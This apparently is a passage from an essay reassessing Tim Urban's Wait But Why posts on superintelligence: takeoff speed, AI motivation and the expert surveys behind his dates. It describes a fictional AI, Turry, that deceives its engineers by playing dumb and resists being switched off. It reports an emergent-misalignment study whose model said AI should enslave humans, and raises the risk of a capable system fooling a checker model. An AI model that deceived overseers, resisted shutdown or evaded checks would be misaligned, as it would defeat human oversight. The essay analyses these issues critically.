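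The uneven abilities of current models are further evidence against the afternoon scenario. Urban's machine has a small child's common sense before it can do any physics. Real systems are developing in roughly the opposite order, learning to do research mathematics before they can reliably count mugs. No model was ever at a four-year-old's level in everything, so there was no such moment for an explosion to start from. Models also gained their abilities over several years and mostly in public, which gave people far more warning than Turry's engineers had.

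None of this settles how fast takeoff would be after AGI. A system counts as an AGI only once it has lost its last serious weaknesses, and by then it may be far better than people at mathematics, programming and much else. The remaining distance to superintelligence could therefore be short, especially as AI already does a growing share of AI research. Waiting for experiments and chips would still slow progress. A takeoff lasting months is more plausible than one lasting minutes, but nobody has observed the transition. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff the most likely kind. Muehlhauser pointed out that this was a minority view even among respondents to the survey Urban used.

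### Is Turry too human?

Urban warns against anthropomorphism, but he calls Turry "she" and describes a character who wants things, makes plans, protects herself and plays dumb. A critic could fairly complain that Turry is the kind of film villain he warned about, with a more mundane motive.

The usual defence is that talk of goals can describe behaviour without implying feelings. People say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, and the description is useful because it predicts the next move. Muehlhauser gives the example of a Predator drone, whose operator sets a destination and leaves the software to work out how to get there, because nobody could list the right response to every combination of take-off point, destination and wind. Turry's deceit can be read in the same way. The machine compares possible actions by how many notes each would lead to, and looking stupid would lead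 to the most.

The defence works only for systems that behave as if they were pursuing a goal across many situations. Muehlhauser thought most AI in 2015 did not. As far as he could tell, Siri had a long list of rules about what to output and no overall aim such as being useful. The AI agents of 2026, which plan and carry out long tasks, fit the description much better, but their goal, unlike Turry's permanent one, usually changes with the next instruction.

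Cegłowski argued that complex minds probably have complex motivations, and that a machine designed to make paperclips might well spend its time writing poems about them. He added that his cleverest roommate did nothing but smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*. Graves replied that a complex system can have a simple aim, as a company does when it tries to maximise its value. If a program ranks plans by the number of paperclips they produce, it will choose building a factory over writing a poem, even if there are good arguments for writing the poem. Graves accepted that people are not maximisers and that engineers might build AI with limited ambitions, but thought this would take effort, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness".

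Graves is right that any goal could be combined with any level of intelligence. Bostrom claims only that this is possible, and Cegłowski gives no reason to think he is wrong. But Turry's story depends on such a combination being likely in a machine that a real company would build, which Bostrom's claim doesn't show. The argument that machines would seek survival and resources has the same limit. Whether a real system would act on Turry's reasons for resisting a switch-off depends on how single-minded it is and what else it values.

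### Is Turry too alien?

Critics can also accuse Urban of the opposite mistake. He argues that a tarantula made far more intelligent than a person would still be a spider inside, with no empathy or humour, and that a superintelligent machine would be even stranger because it isn't biological. He predicts that if Siri ever made itself superintelligent, it would quickly lose its human-like qualities and value human life no more than a calculator does.

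Muehlhauser largely agreed. He wrote that engineers could make a human-like AI on purpose, but that copying human psychology in detail was almost certainly not the fastest way to AGI, so the first AGIs would probably be very alien. Neither writer expected that the most successful systems would learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A large language model is trained to predict what people write, so it picks up their concepts, including moral ones, and learns to write as many kinds of character. Developers then train it further to behave like one of these characters, a helpful assistant.

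That makes it unlike a clever spider without making it a person. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that "alien" can refer to several properties, and discusses the hypothesis that an underlying agent with its own goals produces the human-like character. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) objects that people who call language models an alien intelligence often judge them by behaviour alone and ignore how they produce it.

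Urban's account of motivation has held up less well than his tarantula example. He writes that an AI system's motivation "is whatever we programmed its motivation to be", but his own story about Turry does not quite fit this. The engineers give Turry a goal in an English sentence, but they improve its handwriting through feedback. It writes a note, photographs it, compares it with samples and gets a rating of GOOD or BAD. Developers also shape today's models through feedback, on a far larger scale. The resulting motive isn't written in any line of code, so developers have to test the models to find out what the training did.

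Training sometimes has effects nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or the future of humanity. Yet on a selected set of eight open-ended questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The hostile answers did not appear in a control experiment that used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, so the code alone did not cause them. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to play the sort of character who would secretly sabotage a customer's program.

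This counts against Urban's statement that no AI will ever turn evil as AI does in films. He allowed that somebody might build a malicious machine, but only by programming malice into it. Betley and colleagues' model talked of enslaving humanity without being asked to, which is much closer to a film robot's behavior than to Turry's indifference. But it was only talk, most of the model's answers were still harmless, and it did not form or follow a plan.

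Good conduct can also spread from one situation to another. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the models might misbehave. They trained one model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits.

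Urban thought that a machine would lack empathy unless someone coded it in. These results suggest that developers can instil something that works like values without coding them, partly by explaining the reasons. They do not show that such values would persist in a machine much more intelligent than those Anthropic tested, and the failure of the direct training shows that a good score can easily mislead.

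### Understanding and acting

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had shown it was easier than expected to give a machine an adequate description of what people value. His *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* addressed Yudkowsky and others at MIRI. Earlier writing on AI risk, he argued, had treated this task as very hard because any simple instruction leaves something out. But he said GPT-4 could already judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as well as an ordinary person, and developers could use such a model to check another system's plans.

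The argument weakens several of Urban's examples, such as the machine that uses electrodes to make people happy. He writes that giving a machine a deep understanding of human values is harder than it sounds, but any leading model of 2026 can explain why the electrodes are not what the user meant.

Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that the difficulty was making it care. Urban already makes this point in his story, where Turry eventually knows humans "better than humans know themselves" and uses that knowledge to deceive them. Barnett had not claimed that understanding guarantees good behaviour, so the dispute is partly about which problem people used to think was hard. His proposed check could also fail, because a model that judges ordinary plans well may still approve a bad one that a more capable system has designed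 to get past it.

The experiment with insecure code supports the distinction. Training on six thousand examples of bad programming probably did not teach GPT-4o anything false about right and wrong, but it changed how the model answered. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its agents had misbehaved outside the laboratory. The engineers in Urban's story had to worry that their machine would misinterpret what they meant. Real models usually interpret instructions as intended, but engineers have to find out whether the models will act accordingly when nobody is checking.

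## The charge that it dramatises expert opinion

The charge is that Urban made a divided and uncertain field sound as if it had reached a frightening conclusion. Most of his readers could not judge for themselves when a superintelligent machine might arrive or whether it would be dangerous, so in Part 2 he relies on experts for both a date and two possible outcomes. Because most of his figures come from the Müller–Bostrom survey, the charge depends largely on what that survey found.

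### Who answered

Urban describes the survey as a poll of hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, and 170 answered (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The largest group, with 72 answers, had attended two conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence and its risks. Another 43 had attended a conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, where most people did no technical work and many doubted claims of easy progress. The remaining 55 had no conference in common. Of these, 26 belonged to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and 29 were among the 100 most-cited living AI researchers, a group the paper calls TOP100. About two thirds of the answers came from people who had attended events that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted.

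Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether scepticism explained their silence, but only three answered.

The survey asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The pooled medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Urban concluded that over half of the experts were almost certain AGI would arrive within the lifetime of a teenager in 2015. But those medians left out anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did for the 90% question. Including them lowers the share who gave 2075 or earlier to roughly 42%.

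The paper says its aim was to gauge perceptions, not to make well-founded predictions. It also warns that forecasts of human-level AI tend to place it about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. In 2015, Urban wrote about the 2040 median and told his readers to expect AGI in 25 years.

Answers also depend heavily on the audience and the wording. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 123 people at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference, in which 41% thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years. Urban cites another poll as support, in which 67% expected AGI by 2050. James Barrat conducted that poll at the annual AGI conference, so it mostly shows that two polls of the same community got the same answer.

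### From 2040 to 2060

Survey respondents estimated the probability of superintelligence within two years and within 30 years of human-level AI, but were not asked for a date. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Urban got from 2040 to 2060 by guessing that the median respondent would have given a 50% chance of superintelligence within 20 years of human-level AI. The guess is reasonable, since a straight line between the two answers crosses 50% at 19 years. The same method gives very different dates for the separate groups.

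| Group | Answers | Even odds of human-level AI | Superintelligence within 30 years of that | Urban's sum repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 | 90% | 2055 |
| Philosophy conference | 43 | 2048 | 60% | 2072 |
| Greek association | 26 | 2050 | 55% | 2077 |
| TOP100 | 29 | 2050 | 50% | 2080 |
| Everyone | 170 | 2040 | 75% | 2059 |

Muehlhauser advised using the TOP100 figures and thought the ten-year difference in AGI dates wasn't large. For superintelligence the difference grows to 20 years, because the most-cited researchers also expected a slower takeoff. Only the AGI conference group's answers give a date before 2060, and that group was large enough to make the pooled median much earlier than the others expected.

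The sum is unsound for any of these groups, because adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total. Suppose two jobs must be done one after the other, and each is equally likely to take 10, 20 or 90 years. The median for each job is 20 years, which suggests 40 for both, but only four of the nine equally likely combinations finish within 40 years, and the median total is 100. The survey answers are lopsided in the same direction, with 18 years between the pooled dates for 10% and 50% and 35 between those for 50% and 90%. A proper calculation would therefore probably give a date later than 2060. It would also need each person's answers to both questions, since somebody who expects AGI late might expect a quick takeoff after it. Urban calls 2060 the view at the centre of the expert world, but possibly no respondent held it.

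### Between immortality and extinction

Urban reports that respondents gave, on average, a 52% chance of a good or extremely good outcome, 17% of a neutral one and 31% of a bad or extremely bad one. He merges the paper's five categories into three, which hides the information most relevant to his argument. The averages were 24% for extremely good, 28% for good on balance, 17% for neutral, 13% for bad on balance and 18% for extremely bad, which the survey defined as an existential catastrophe. The three middle categories together received 58%. Among the TOP100, they received 72%, and existential catastrophe only 8%.

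This undermines Urban's claim near the end of Part 2 that most experts think the outcome will be extreme and permanent. Only the AGI conference group put more than half of the probability on the two extremes, and its total was just 52%. An "extremely good" outcome also need not mean immortality.

Urban partly answers this charge by noting that the experts were asked about human-level AI, and that a question about superintelligence would probably have produced fewer neutral answers. That is plausible, because a more powerful machine could do more good or more harm. But it is his own inference, yet he presents the stark choice as the experts' opinion.

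He also writes that "over three quarters of the experts" fell into two groups, which he names Confident Corner and Anxious Avenue. Wait But Why gives no list or count of these experts. The figure seems to describe the writers Urban read, and people who write about superintelligence are more likely than other AI researchers to think it matters. Muehlhauser noticed a similar problem when Urban was surprised that Kurzweil's critics accepted Kurzweil's vision of the future as possible. Muehlhauser replied that most AI scientists would probably say it obviously couldn't happen.

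Muehlhauser's other correction goes against the charge. Many people on Anxious Avenue were gloomier than Urban had suggested and put the chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction at 65% to 85%.

### Vivid stories and nearer harms

A story with many steps is less likely to come true than any one of its steps, but added detail makes it easier to picture and often easier to believe. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge the more detailed story to be more likely. If a scenario needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. Readers who have pictured Turry's engineers coughing on the office floor may easily forget to multiply. Urban's defenders can fairly reply that Turry is only an illustration and that extinction could happen in many other ways, but then the story adds nothing to the evidence.

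Gary Marcus has made a similar complaint about "AI 2027", a detailed scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Unlike Urban's story, the scenario included numbers that people could check within a year. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

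A more practical complaint is about Urban's advice that existential risk is the only thing we should be obsessing over. He mentions unemployment but discusses it only in a footnote, where he expects some system of redistribution to take care of it. Experts now think smaller disasters are much more likely than the largest ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers in May and June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Respondents most often expected this to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The median expert also gave about a one-in-four chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two more of today's largest democracies would become authoritarian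 by 2040.

Urban could reply that the size of a disaster matters as well as its probability. The same experts estimated that, if progress is rapid, there is a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is over 800 million people, so even a small chance deserves a great deal of attention. Other risks can still deserve attention, and some precautions, such as securing infrastructure against AI-driven attacks, would help with both catastrophic and other risks.

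### What Urban told his readers

Urban acknowledges the disagreement. He calls his date speculative and says the survey figures represent only the centre of expert opinion. He reports that Paul Allen, Marcus, Ernest Davis and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor thought Kurzweil had vastly underestimated the difficulty, and that Dreyfus doubted superintelligence would ever arrive. His reading list includes Marcus's "Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again" and Theodore Modis's "The Singularity Myth". He wants readers to join one of the expert camps, but is content for them to be "totally uncertain", the position at the exact centre of his chart.

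Urban also published a rebuke from Eric Drexler, who coined the term "gray goo". Part 2 describes gray goo as a scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume all life on Earth in three and a half hours. After the post appeared, Drexler emailed Urban: "People love scare stories, and this one belongs with the zombies." Urban added the email to the post but left the frightening calculation above it, and self-copying robots still kill people in Turry's story.

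So Urban doesn't conceal the sceptics, though he gives far more of the essay to the two dramatic outcomes. Later surveys also suggest that he was right to treat extinction as a serious concern among researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 16 times as many as had answered Müller and Bostrom. Most were optimistic. But *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

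The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were calmer, at least about a scenario in which AI progresses slowly. In that case, they gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Even so, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey reported in November wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

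### Researchers' dates since 2015

Even in larger surveys, the answers depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2047. They asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the median was 2116. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, defines the two milestones in nearly the same terms, yet the answers are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that optimists are more likely to be in the sample.

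Experts gave a later date than Urban's in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, said 2047. The survey's definition required an AGI to outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Urban's median came from a less demanding question, about most professions and a typical worker, so the ten-year difference does not mean that experts have become more sceptical.

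In their shorter-term forecasts, experts have often expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In 2025, a quarter of experts gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

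### Forecasters' dates in 2026

Specialist AI forecasters now give much earlier dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That level of ability is close to Urban's definition of superintelligence, for which he gave a date more than 30 years later.

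Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI had caused most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%. That is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it also shows that their model had been badly wrong, and the new dates depend on a very recent change continuing.

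Paul Christiano, whom Muehlhauser named in 2017 as a relative optimist about AI safety, has moved in the same direction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that by November Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted developers to pause. The round-up also has a section on the many people who remain sceptical.

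Like the audience at Oxford in 2012, these forecasters are not a random sample. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group as roughly typical of junior professionals in the AI safety community. Half of the group expected human-level AI by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of extremely bad results. But their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research in 2025 were mostly accurate, so their unusual views did not make them poor judges of near-term progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is broader, but it gave its dates six months before METR's estimate appeared.

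### A bet, two predictions and Urban since 2015

Urban says in a footnote that Kapor has bet Kurzweil $20,000 that AGI will not exist by 2030. The bet, made in 2002, is actually about whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under its rules, judges hold long text conversations with a machine and several people, and the machine must convince most of the judges that it is human. Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine able to do most human jobs would very likely pass a Turing test. But a machine could pass without being able to do most jobs, so Kurzweil could win the bet without AGI having arrived.

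Muehlhauser's reply to Urban contains two forecasts. In May 2015 he wrote that computers would soon beat people at Go, and DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He also expected machine translation to remain worse than a mid-level human translator for at least ten more years. This forecast is harder to score because he named no languages or test. Microsoft announced in 2018 that it had matched human translators on Chinese news, but it had judged sentences one at a time. In a later study, professional translators who read whole articles preferred the human versions. By 2025, large language models translated so well between major languages that his forecast looks too cautious for everyday text, though it is easier to defend for literature and less common languages.

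Urban returned to AI in 2017 in a long post about Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. The post explained Musk's hope that people could keep up with AI by connecting their brains to it. Urban does not appear to have published a formal reassessment of the series, even after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew much wider public attention to AI. Part 2 still gives 2060 as the median expert's date for superintelligence.
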